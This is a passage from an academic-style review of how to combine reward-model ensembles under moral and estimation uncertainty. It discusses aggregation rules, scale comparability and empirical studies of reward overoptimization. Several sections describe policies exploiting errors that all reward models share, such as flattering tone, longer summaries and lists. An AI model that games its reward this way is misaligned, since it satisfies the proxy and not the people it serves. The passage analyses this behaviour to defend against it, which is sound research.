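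Disagreement between people can also be evidence about morality. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue that when reasonable people judge moral questions differently, the rational response is to become less certain. If annotators' judgements are evidence of this kind, Condorcet's jury theorem supports following the majority. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters almost never judge independently. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, so people who turned to voting because they doubted that there was one can't easily appeal to it.

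They give another reason to consult people. Doing so might make an AI system's constraints legitimate even if nobody can show that the constraints are correct. A set of reward models fitted to groups could therefore represent moral uncertainty or a problem of fair treatment, and the preference data doesn't determine which. Baum and Slavkovik think relying on people's preferences only moves the moral choices elsewhere, since someone still has to decide whose preferences count, how to measure them and which rule to apply.

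### Whether the source should matter

The argument from Sophie's chicken concludes that a decision rule shouldn't depend on whether the uncertainty is moral or empirical. For copies and moral theories, this conflicts less with the points above than it seems to, because an engineer can maximise expected value in both cases. With copies, the engineer has to correct the scores for error before comparing responses.

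Suppose the true quality of the responses to a prompt has a variance of 1, and two responses have mean scores 2 points and 1.2 points above average. The copies disagree widely about the first response, so the engineer estimates that the error in its mean score has a variance of 3, compared with 0.2 for the second. If quality and error both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule divides each response's lead over the average by 1 plus its error variance. The expected leads are then 0.5 and 1, so the second response has the higher expected quality despite its lower score. This correction resembles a penalty for disagreement, but the engineer is risk-neutral, and unlike a penalty, the correction also raises below-average scores. The demanding theory's score of 10 for Alice's bed nets needs no such correction, because it is part of the theory and not a noisy measurement.

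Sophie's case doesn't bear on fairness between groups. An engineer can know exactly what every group wants and still not know what to do. Rawls's thought experiment turned fairness into a problem about uncertainty, but using it already assumes a view of what fairness is.

Engineers may not know why their reward models disagree. Lou and colleagues try to measure two sources of uncertainty separately. Each of their models predicts a spread of scores to represent variation in human preferences. The largest gap between any two of three copies with different random seeds represents what the models haven't learned. They say that the two sources are usually hard to tell apart, and recommend filtering out scores with high uncertainty from either one. Policies trained on the more certain scores did better than policies trained on all of them. Filtering makes sense if high uncertainty marks a bad score.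 But if people disagree about a response, filtering removes contested questions from training, and the policy will handle them as the starting model did.

### Weights and credences

An engineer who treats the equal weights of a five-member ensemble as credences would have to believe that each copy has a 0.2 probability of giving the true rewards. Nobody believes that, since all five are almost certainly wrong somewhere. The spread of the scores shows how much results vary between training runs, and it can change when the evidence doesn't. For example, starting all five copies with the same scoring layer would probably bring their scores closer together without teaching the engineer anything more about the annotators.

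Adding near-copies also shifts the weights without any new evidence. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* measures such duplication with an effective number of judges, where a judge is any model that scores responses. If the errors of J judges have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the mean of their scores is as accurate as the mean of

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In a test with real reward models, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. By the formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited supply of judges would be worth only 1.8.

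The evidence that unequal weights work better than equal ones is weak. On 120 mathematics problems, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* compared the plain mean with five alternatives, including weights fitted to the correlations between the judges' errors. None chose correct answers detectably more often than the mean. The test could easily have missed a real difference, because the model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems.

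The probabilities in a Bayesian reward model are closer to real credences. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including one that keeps a language model fixed and assigns probabilities to the possible weights of a final scoring layer. Any reward function that such a layer can't express gets a credence of zero. The version in the comparison also simplifies the calculation to save computing time, so its uncertainty estimate depends on which pairs of responses the annotators compared, but not on which response they chose. The estimate can show that the data contains few comparisons of a certain kind, but not that the annotators disagreed.

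### Whether disagreement predicts error

Even if the weights aren't credences, an ensemble's variance would be useful if it were higher where the scores were wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this with active learning, in which a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. If reward models disagree where their training has gaps, labelling the examples they disagree on should improve them faster than labelling random ones. Gleave and Irving tried selecting the pairs of summaries with the highest variance, and also tried selecting the example that a randomly chosen ensemble member scored highest. Active learning brought no significant improvement on real human data. On synthetic data, where they knew exactly how noisy the labels were, disagreement moderately predicted error, and did so better in larger ensembles.

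Besides the Bayesian method, *RewardUQ* tests ensembles of small scoring networks attached to one language model, ensembles of lightly retrained versions of a language model, and a single model run repeatedly with random parts switched off. Each method gives a response a score and an interval around it. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for two responses don't overlap. The evaluation credits methods for confident correct predictions and penalizes them for confident mistakes.

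The Bayesian method did best in most settings, but did worse than the small scoring networks on one of the three training datasets. The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model fixed did much better if it had already been trained to score responses. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their greater overconfidence.

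The methods were about equally well calibrated. For the two language models examined most closely, the predicted chance that people would prefer a response was off by less than 10 percentage points on average, and the average error for the intervals was below 1 point. However, very wide intervals would get a perfect score on the second measure, because it counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the interval. *RewardUQ* also does not train policies on the scores, so it does not test whether the intervals stay accurate when a policy learns to exploit errors in the scores. And since every method builds on a single pretrained language model, a flaw in that model could affect every member of an ensemble without making them disagree.

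### Errors that every member shares

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the ideal KL-penalised policy for the mean of n reward models, which have bounded scores and come from independent runs of one training procedure. Let r\* be the true reward, and r̄ the average that the procedure would give over endless runs. The paper proves that as n increases, the policy's expected true reward approaches that of a policy trained on r̄, and the gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. If r̄ equals r\*, the policy approaches the best one possible for that KL penalty, but if the procedure is biased, it approaches the ideal policy for the biased reward.

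Suppose an exploit deserves a score of 2, but the procedure scores it at 9 on average, with a standard deviation of 3 between runs. The mean of five models will usually be within about 1.3 points of 9, and the mean of 500 within about 0.13, so adding models makes the ensemble more consistent without correcting the error. A weak KL penalty makes the damage much worse, as it does with a single faulty model.

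An engineer can't use the rate to work out how many models to train, because the bound behind it contains a constant that could be as large as exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute reward. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 5 billion. The theorem also covers only the mean rule. The minimum rule or a variance penalty would reduce the exploit's reward here, because the runs vary so much, but neither would expose the error if every run scored the exploit at exactly 9.

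*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* explains why disagreement misses such errors. Suppose each judge's score is the response's true quality plus an error with variance σ², and the errors have an average correlation of ρ. Then

variance of the mean's error = σ² · [ 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J ],

expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for one response. The two quantities always add up to σ². With five judges and σ² = 1, they take these values.

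| Correlation of errors | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean's error | Limit on overstatement, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 2.26 |

As the judges' errors become more alike, the ensemble looks more certain but its mean becomes less accurate. If the errors follow a bell curve, the last column gives an upper limit on the average amount by which the winning response's mean score exceeds its true quality. The limit is √(2v · log K), where v is the variance of the mean's error and K is the number of responses. Choosing from 12,500 responses instead of 16 would raise it by about 84%.

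No statistic computed from the scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose all five judges score response P at 9 and response Q at 5. P may really be better by 4 points, or Q may deserve the 9 and P the 5, with all five judges rewarding P's flattering tone. The scores are the same in both cases, so their means, variances and correlations are too. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves this in general. Subtracting any amount from a response's true quality and adding it to every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged.

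An engineer therefore needs an outside measure of quality or a further assumption about the errors. Noise in this measure looks exactly like an error that all the judges share, so the figure of 1.5 effective judges, which relied on another learned judge as the measure, may be too low. Two measures with unrelated noise would solve the problem. But when *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* compared two learned judges from different model families, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Outside checks are therefore least dependable on open-ended prompts, where values are most likely to matter.

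### A mistake in every theory

A person's moral theories can share an error too, because a single bias could affect every theory the person takes seriously. MacAskill and colleagues list vested interests, peers, culture, religion, upbringing and evolution among the sources of moral bias. People usually can't see their own biases, and they correct too little for the ones they know about.

If Susan had never considered that chimpanzees might matter morally, giving the whole dose to the human patient would be best under all her theories. Averaging, maximin, the parliament and any other rule that respects dominance would all select that option. The rules' agreement would give her no further reason to think the choice was right. The jury theorem has the same weakness. If 101 independent voters are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

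Susan could set aside some credence for theories she hasn't thought of, but she can't include them in an average because she doesn't have their scores. The engineer has an advantage, at least in principle, because people can read a policy's responses and notice a flaw that none of the reward models penalized. A person checking their own moral conclusions has to use judgement shaped by the same upbringing as those conclusions.

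### Whether moral uncertainty should guide action at all

Externalists such as Harman and Weatherson think the source of uncertainty matters. On their view, an engineer could average copies of a reward model to reduce estimation error, but would have no similar reason to average rival moral views.

Weatherson objects that caring about rightness as such is a kind of fetish. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person cares both about rightness and about what makes acts right, such as keeping a promise. Someone who cared only about the features they currently think important would have no motive to change if they learned they were mistaken. Weatherson also accepts that a person may avoid an act because it might be cowardly or free riding. Someone unsure whether machismo is a virtue or a vice then has a reason to prefer an act that is certainly compassionate to one that is macho. This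 seems to allow much of the concern for moral uncertainty that his objection was meant to rule out.

The charge of fetishism is also unconvincing when applied to engineering. An engineer who wants a policy to serve the true reward, whatever it turns out to be, has much the same attitude that Weatherson criticises, but in an engineer it seems sensible.

Harman objects that moral ignorance is no excuse, because believing a wrong act is required already involves caring too little about what makes it wrong. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone doesn't excuse an atrocity. But they say Susan deserves no blame for splitting the medicine, because she did her best to find out what was right and then avoided the risk of a grave wrong. Harman could answer that someone who reflects carefully and still concludes that an atrocity is required has revealed what they care about. The reply from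 MacAskill and colleagues works better for Susan, who chooses the cautious option, than for people who are sincerely and badly wrong.

Moral uncertainty can also lead to a regress, because a person who is unsure about ethics may be unsure how to act under that uncertainty, then unsure how to handle that doubt, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues answer that people can only think through a few levels of doubt, and suggest acting on the first level at which one has no doubts. They admit that any such proposal includes a rule that applies even to people who reject it. An engineer who can't decide between using the mean and the minimum of the reward models' scores has a similar problem, since averaging the two rules requires choosing weights for them.

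Their most persuasive argument may be in a footnote. Susan can pay $5 for a letter from her future self explaining what she came to believe about chimpanzees after long reflection. Buying the letter seems wise. But the best plan is to keep the $5 and treat the human patient if chimpanzees don't matter, or keep the $5 and treat the chimpanzee if they matter as much as people. Neither theory recommends buying the letter, so the reason to buy it must come from her uncertainty.

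### What would settle the question

An engineer could separate the sources of disagreement by training 27 reward models, one for each combination of three random seeds, three scoring criteria and three groups of annotators, and measuring how much of the variation in scores comes from each factor. Collecting more labels should reduce the variation between seeds but leave most of the variation between criteria and groups. The engineer could then combine the models into one reward by correcting for error across seeds, weighting any criteria they were morally unsure about by their credence in each, and using a bargaining procedure between the groups. Comparing a policy trained on that reward with one trained on the plain average of all 27 models would show whether distinguishing the sources matters in practice.

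Errors that reward models share need a large outside check. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* used exact answers to mathematics problems to try to guarantee a limit on how far search could inflate the scores. It had 80 pairs of responses and estimated that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000.

Moral questions have no answer key, but changes of mind provide some evidence of overconfidence. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that someone who is 99% confident in utilitarianism and abandons it within a year was probably overconfident. Engineers could ask annotators to judge the same responses again after reading the best opposing arguments, and put less weight on judgements that often change. Whether anyone should act on moral credences at all is a philosophical question that a larger ensemble wouldn't help to answer.

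## Whether scores share a common scale

Even if moral credences should guide action, we can't average over theories without knowing how many points on one theory equal a point on another. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine recording one theory's scores in "utils" and another's in "micro-utils". The second theory's numbers would be a million times larger for the same stakes, so it would dominate the average. That mistake is easy to correct because the conversion rate is known, but there may be no conversion rate between utilitarianism and a theory of duties. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* compares averaging such theories to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

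### What a theory's numbers can express

MacAskill and colleagues set out a grid of the situations a decision-maker might face. The rows describe what each theory measures. A theory on a *ratio scale* has a real zero, so one option can be twice as choiceworthy as another. A theory on an *interval scale* fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between options but has no real zero. An *ordinal* theory only ranks options, and a *preorder* leaves some pairs unranked. The columns describe what can be compared between theories, and each entry gives the rule that MacAskill and colleagues favour.

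| Within each theory | Units and levels comparable | Only units | Only levels | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio scale | Expected choiceworthiness | Expected choiceworthiness | Not studied | Not studied |
| Interval scale | Expected choiceworthiness | Expected choiceworthiness | Not studied | Variance voting |
| Ordinal | Impossible | Impossible | Not studied | Borda rule |
| Preorder | Impossible | Impossible | Not studied | Discussed briefly |

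Some cells are impossible because a theory that only ranks options has no units to compare. MacAskill and colleagues set aside comparisons of levels to keep their task manageable, so they offer little guidance on the minimum rule, which depends on such comparisons. They do mention work by Christian Tarsney and Ron Aboodi, who argue that any rule for ordinal theories with comparable levels must at least respect stochastic dominance.

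Purely ordinal theories may be rarer than they seem. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes a theory that ranks giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school. If the theory were purely ordinal, it couldn't imply that the bombing is much worse than the smaller donation, which is absurd. The paper suggests that many theories roughly measure the gaps between options, and that a range of numbers represents these theories better than a single number or a ranking alone.

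### Whether theories can be compared

Sceptics hold that scores can never, or almost never, be compared between theories. Their most general argument starts from how a theory ranks gambles. Within one theory, the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C if getting B for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of A or C. Rankings of such gambles determine the theory's scores except for the zero and the unit. If a theory consists only of its rankings, its unit can't be compared with another theory's.

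MacAskill and colleagues think this argument would rule out comparisons between moral views that people make all the time. For example, we can sensibly say that James considers extramarital sex a minor wrong while Jane considers it an abomination. A sceptic could answer that Jane merely ranks it lower among acts than James does, but then it would be hard to explain why Sophie, who is unsure whether chickens are persons, should care how much is at stake if they are.

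Another sceptical argument is that natural ways of comparing moral theories have absurd results. Brian Hedden considers someone who is unsure whether total or average wellbeing matters, and who counts a unit of one as equal to a unit of the other. She could raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, she should do this unless she is more than 99.9999999916% sure that the average is what matters. MacAskill and colleagues reply that Edward Teller, before the first atomic test, raised the possibility that the blast would ignite the atmosphere. That hypothesis would have dominated any calculation of expected value, but this was no reason to think that destroying the planet would be less bad if Teller were right. The reply answers the complaint about large stakes, but it doesn't show that a unit of total wellbeing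 is worth a unit of average wellbeing.

Structuralists accept that theories can be compared, and derive the exchange rate from the pattern of each theory's scores, for instance by giving all theories the same range or variance. MacAskill and colleagues reject this as an account of how theories really compare, and use equal variance only as a fallback. Suppose one version of utilitarianism counts only humans, and another also counts animals at half the value of a human.

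| Outcome | Humans only | Humans and animals | Humans and animals, rescaled to the same range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

Rescaling implies that someone who comes to care about animals now values people a fifth as much as before. It seems more natural to say that she values people as much as she always did and now thinks more is at stake.

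One way to put moral theories on a common scale is to match them where they agree, but agreement can be hard to define. Andrew Sepielli once proposed finding three options whose differences in value have the same ratio under both theories, then treating those differences as equal across the theories. Suppose a utilitarian values a life by its length, and a prioritarian by the square root of its length. Two 16-year-olds will each live nine more years if rescued. Under both theories, the second rescue adds as much value as the first, so the proposal equates the utilitarian's 9 points with the prioritarian's √25 − √16 = 1. If the two people are 64, it equates 9 points with √73 − √64, or about 0.54. One prioritarian point is therefore worth 9 utilitarian points in the first case and about 17 in the second. Sepielli has since abandoned the proposal.

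MacAskill and colleagues instead treat choiceworthiness as a real quantity, like mass. Two worlds could have the same ratios of mass even though everything in one is twice as heavy. Similarly, two theories could rank every gamble identically even though the stakes are twice as high on one of them. Someone who used to favour her family might decide that strangers matter as much as her family always did, or that her family matters as little as strangers did. Either way she becomes impartial and makes the same choices, but more is at stake on the first view. "Utilitarianism" then names a class of theories that differ in their stakes, and finding the exchange rate means dividing one's credence among them.

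This account explains how a comparison between theories could be true, but finding the right one still depends on intuition. The account also requires moral properties that exist independently of anyone's attitudes. MacAskill and colleagues concede that theories based on a different view of those properties may still not be comparable with the rest.

Jennifer Carr proposed in 2020 to do without theories and average over the possible values of an option's "genuine" choiceworthiness. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons* objects that the agent still needs grounds for treating a value on one moral hypothesis as larger than a value on another.

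### The constant that training leaves free

Reward models have the same problem because of how they are trained. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward model training as logistic regression on differences between scores, so adding any constant C(x) to all of a model's scores for a prompt x does not affect the fit.

Adding a constant C(x) to a reward model's scores for a prompt x doesn't affect a policy trained on that model alone, because the ideal policy's normalising constant Z(x) absorbs the factor exp(C(x)/β). A policy trained on the mean of several models' scores is also unaffected, since their constants average to a single constant for each prompt. The constants can affect a policy trained on the median or the minimum, as Eisenstein and colleagues warn, because those rules compare scores from different models.

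In the running example, models 1 and 2 both give responses A, B and C scores of 12, 4 and 5. The table shows which response wins under each rule, and the reward it gets, when only model 3's scores change.

| Model 3's scores for A, B, C | Mean rule | Minimum rule | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0, 4, 11 | A (8) | C (5) | B (4) |
| Plus 10: 10, 14, 21 | A (11.33) | A (10) | A (10.89) |
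| Times 3: 0, 12, 33 | C (14.33) | C (5) | B (−0.44) |

Adding 10 to model 3's scores changes the winner under the minimum rule and the variance penalty, even though the model's preferences and predictions stay the same. Multiplying its scores by 3 changes the mean rule's winner from A to C, although the model's ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps between its scores stay the same.

The mean therefore needs common units, and the variance penalty needs both common units and common levels. Tripling doesn't change the variance penalty's result here, but halving model 3's original scores would change it from B to C. The minimum strictly needs only common levels, but in practice it needs common units too, because aligning two models' zeros doesn't align their other scores unless their units match. For example, after the shift of 10, multiplying model 3's scores by 0.3 changes the minimum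 rule's result from A back to C.

### Whether log-odds supply a unit

Bradley-Terry models seem to share a common unit. Their scores are in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers one response to another, so a lead of 1 point always means a 73% chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring response. Tripling a model's scores would change its predictions, so if several models all predict the same judges accurately, their units can't differ by a factor of 3. Such models belong in the grid's column for comparable units without comparable levels.

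The unit of a reward model's scores is less well defined in practice. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that preference datasets usually contain only one judgement for each pair, which can't show how often judges would repeat the choice. A flexible model may be able to fit every recorded choice. Widening all the gaps between its scores then always improves the fit, so the size of its unit will depend on when the engineer stops training.

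Careless judging also changes the unit of the scores. Suppose careful judges would prefer a response 95% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 2.9 points in reward. If they clicked at random on 30% of comparisons, the rate would fall to 81.5% and the lead to 1.5 points. In an average of two groups' reward models, the careless group would lose about half its influence, even though its preferences are just as strong.

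Even a perfectly fitted score gap measures how predictably judges choose, which can be very different from how much the choice matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice. Judges would prefer the better response nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the formula assigns equally large gaps to the two improvements. Serious questions can also produce small gaps. If judges split evenly over a response about assisted dying, the gap is zero, even though almost none of them think the question is trivial.

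The scale of a reward model's scores reflects how consistently the judges agreed. This doesn't make the average of several copies of one model incoherent, because all the copies estimate the same thing. But averaging a grammar model with a medical safety model trades good grammar against safety at a rate that depends on that agreement.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only comparisons can always find the model a developer would prefer. In their example, one model fixes a critical medical error and another makes small improvements on two other prompts. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, but if the medical fix is worth 100 and the small improvements 0.2 each, the first is far better. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a similar limit for raters with hidden differences, but this one arises even with a single judge.

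One proposal is to ask people how much they would pay for the better response. Five labellers did this for each of more than 25,000 pairs, which reportedly took 6–10% longer than just choosing the better response. An answer about data structures was valued at 6.34 more than a spreadsheet error message, while one accurate answer was valued at only 0.13 more than another. The amounts were more tightly clustered than the Bradley-Terry formula implies. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices, but this is weak support because only the first model had learned from amounts.

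Measuring preferences in money doesn't fully solve the problem of comparing people either, because the payments were hypothetical and a dollar means more to a poor labeller than to a rich one. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. This brings back a structural assumption, since someone who cares intensely about every response ends up with the same spread as someone who barely cares.

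*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers the strength of preferences from implicit signals, such as how fast annotators answer. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, but some people are quicker than others, so the method ranks comparisons by speed only within a group, such as one annotator's answers. In simulations, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61–83% of the data. Because it ignores differences in speed between annotators, it can't show which annotator's preference is stronger. Rescaling all the predicted scores also leaves its measure of success unchanged, so even a perfect result wouldn't establish a common unit.

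### Choosing a zero

The free constant is easier to deal with than the unit. Eisenstein and colleagues use a training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. If the penalty worked perfectly, each model's zero would be halfway between the scores of the two responses that the annotators compared.

Centring each model's scores on a compared pair is a convention, and a different pair can give a different result. In the running example, if the annotators had compared A with B, centring each model on that pair would make A the winner under the minimum rule. If they had compared B with C, or A with C, the winner would be C. The convention is good enough for copies trained on the same pairs, because it is the same for all of them. It works less well for models trained on different data, where one model's zero may lie between two excellent responses and another's between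 two terrible ones.

Eisenstein and colleagues note that models trained on labels for individual responses, such as whether a summary is factual, have no free constant. An engineer can also subtract the score of a *reference response* to the same prompt, which cancels C(x) exactly. Under the minimum rule, the reference then has a reward of 0, much like the disagreement point in bargaining, and another response has a positive reward only if every model prefers it to the reference. The rule picks C when B is the reference, since all three models prefer C to B, but it picks A when A is the reference, because no other response beats A on every model.

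Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, go a step further. They call a response "good" if a judge would prefer it to the reference. They want a policy that multiplies each response's original probability by its chance of being good, raised to a power that controls the strength of the effect. By the formula for the ideal KL-penalised policy, the right reward is then the logarithm of that chance:

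u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) ).

This log-sigmoid reward rises almost linearly while a response is worse than the reference, then flattens out. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, training on raw scores with β = 1 multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about ten. With the transformed reward, the factor is only about 1.01.

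Adding the transformed rewards of several models gives the logarithm of the chance that a response is good on all of them, if the judgements are independent. A response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness has the same total raw score as one that beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness, but the first has an 81% chance of being good on both and the second about 45%. In the running example with B as the reference, the chances are 0.02 for A, 0.125 for B and 0.53 for C, so this method ranks C first.

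Wang and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, as the theory predicts for a single model. Using the log-sigmoid without a reference gave worse results than ordinary training, which fits the point that a score of zero has no meaning by itself. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the score that 85% of the starting model's responses fall below. A lower reference makes a reward flatten out sooner, so choosing references has much of the same effect as choosing weights.

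The sum works poorly for copies of a model because it assumes independence. If five identical models each give a response a 90% chance of being good, the method puts its overall chance at 59%. The sum also doesn't suit rival moral theories, because an option only has to be good according to the true one, and the chance of that is the credence-weighted average of the separate chances. The sum makes most sense for values that all matter at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Even then, it measures how likely a response is to fall short of the reference, but not how badly.

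Later work hasn't produced an agreed way to choose the zero. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions normalising the rewards, or giving the answer "I don't know" a reward of zero. It notes that both rely on criteria from outside the data, and calls a principled choice an open problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step before using a single score as a measure of confidence, for example to block unsafe responses.

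### Minimax regret

An engineer can avoid choosing a zero point for each reward model by using *regret*, which is how far a response scores below the best available response on a given model. *Minimax regret* picks the response whose largest regret across the models is smallest.

| Response | Regret on models 1 and 2 | Regret on model 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 8 |
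| C | 7 | 0 | **7** |

C wins, and it still wins if we add 10 to model 3's scores, because the model's best score also rises by 10 and every regret stays the same. This is in effect the minimum rule with each model's scores measured relative to its highest-scoring response.

Minimax regret still needs common units. If model 3's scores were half as large, A's largest regret would be 5.5, and A would win. The rule also depends on which responses are available. Suppose the language model samples a response D, which models 1 and 2 score at 20 and model 3 at −10. D's largest regret is 21, but adding it raises C's to 15 and leaves A's at 11, so A now wins. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes the related point that a limit on regret for one set of options doesn't generally carry over to another.

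Minimax regret has a more serious problem when one model is faulty. In the earlier example, the sound answer scores 8 on every model, while the exploit scores 1,000 on the faulty model and 2 on the rest. The sound answer has a regret of 992 on the faulty model, and the exploit's largest regret is 6. Minimax regret picks the exploit, and unlike the mean rule, it would do so however little weight the engineer gave the faulty model. The minimum rule with an ordinary reference response would reject the exploit, so it is the safer fix for an ensemble under heavy optimisation.

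### Testing an exchange rate

An engineer could test whether copies of a reward model share a unit by having many judges compare the same pairs of responses. The engineer would then check how much each model's score gaps must be scaled to predict how often the judges preferred each response. If one model's gaps had to be tripled while the others fitted well, its unit would be wrong, and the engineer could correct it. The test would have to include responses from the trained policy, because a model's gaps may be accurate on ordinary responses but wrong on the unusual ones that training produces.

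Reward models for different people or values also need a measure of importance. Engineers could ask each group to trade better responses against something all the groups use, such as money or waiting time, and check whether the exchange rates stay stable across topics. Stable rates would show that each group has a consistent scale, but not that a minute of waiting matters equally to everyone, which is partly a moral judgement.

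No experiment can measure the exchange rate between two moral theories, but a decision may not require an exact one. Alice's bed nets have an expected choiceworthiness of 3 and her dinner 0.7, so the nets are the better choice unless a point on the lenient theory is worth more than about 4.3 points on the demanding one. She can therefore be quite unsure of the exchange rate and still know what to do. In the running example, the mean rule chooses A unless model 3's unit is worth more than about 1.27 of the others', so the engineer would need to know that unit to within about a quarter.

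## How trained models behave under each rule

A shared scale and an aggregation rule determine the reward, but not how a policy will behave after thousands of training steps. Researchers have mostly tested this behavior with nearly identical reward models, so there is much more evidence about how the rules handle reward model errors than about how they handle moral disagreement.

### Small reward models and noisy labels

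Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison in 2023. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and in the main runs five reward models, each with 44 million parameters, scored its responses. The gold model supplied the training labels and later scored the results.

With accurate labels, the ensemble raised the final gold score in best-of-n sampling by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the gain was up to about 75%. The minimum rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization even at n = 12,500, but the mean rule did when the labels were noisy.

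Those percentages depend on where the gold model's scale has its zero, so win rates are easier to interpret. The table shows how often each rule's response got a higher gold score than the response obtained with a single reward model when the labels were noisy.

| Size of reward models | Method | Mean rule | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | Best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.2% |
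| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million | Reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The gain of about 75% therefore corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons. The two rules are close in best-of-n, but the variance penalty leads by 7 or 8 points under reinforcement learning, probably because training can move the policy much further from the starting model, making it more likely to produce responses that one member overrates. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training under the mean rule, but only about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1.

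Without a KL penalty, the minimum rule and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A policy trained on a single reward model needed β = 0.2, which considerably limited its performance.

Training on the single best reward model, the counterpart of My Favourite Theory, looks risky on this evidence. The reward model with the highest validation loss didn't lead to overoptimization, while some with lower losses did. An engineer who picked the model that best predicted held-out preferences could therefore have picked an exploitable one.

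### Human labels and larger reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising articles without factual errors. They trained most of these models on human preferences. For each task, they trained a set of 25 reward models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Each set came from five pretraining runs, so they could compare ensembles whose members came from different runs with ensembles whose members shared one. Coste and colleagues had used only ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run.

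In a test of the largest reward models, either a single model or an ensemble of five picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, and a still larger reward model judged whether the pick beat the original model's summary. Under the mean rule, the ensemble's pick won 90% of the time when the five members came from different pretraining runs and 87.3% when they shared one, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. The next table compares the rules, using members from different pretraining runs.

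| Rule | Summaries, smallest reward models | Summaries, largest | Assistant replies, largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 72.1% | **90.0%** | **81.6%** |
| Mean minus standard deviation | **73.1%** | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Single reward model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |

The mean usually performed best or nearly best, and Eisenstein and colleagues judged the minimum worse overall. For the largest summarisation models, though, the choice of rule mattered less than whether the ensemble members were pretrained separately. The cautious rules had a slight advantage only with small summarisation models. This fits the earlier study, whose main reward models were even smaller.

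The cautious rules showed no clear advantage over the mean in reinforcement learning either. On the assistant task, with the smallest reward models and a weak KL penalty, the judge's average score was −0.35 for policies trained on a single reward model and 1.22 for policies trained on the mean of five reward models from different pretraining runs. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean lowered the score to 0.64. Eisenstein and colleagues did not tabulate reinforcement learning results for the minimum.

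The ensemble also failed to prevent some changes in the policy's writing. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies in the preference data were lists, but after training, about 50% of the policy's replies were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. The short summaries from training for factual accuracy also contained fewer numbers, which left fewer chances for error.

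Eisenstein and colleagues explain that every member rewarded these changes, so combining the members couldn't remove them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved a version of this for the mean. The explanation may be too strong for lists. Policies trained on three of the five members reached about 50%, which suggests that the other two rewarded lists less. The minimum rule might have limited the use of lists, but the analysis used only the mean.

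### Why the two studies differ

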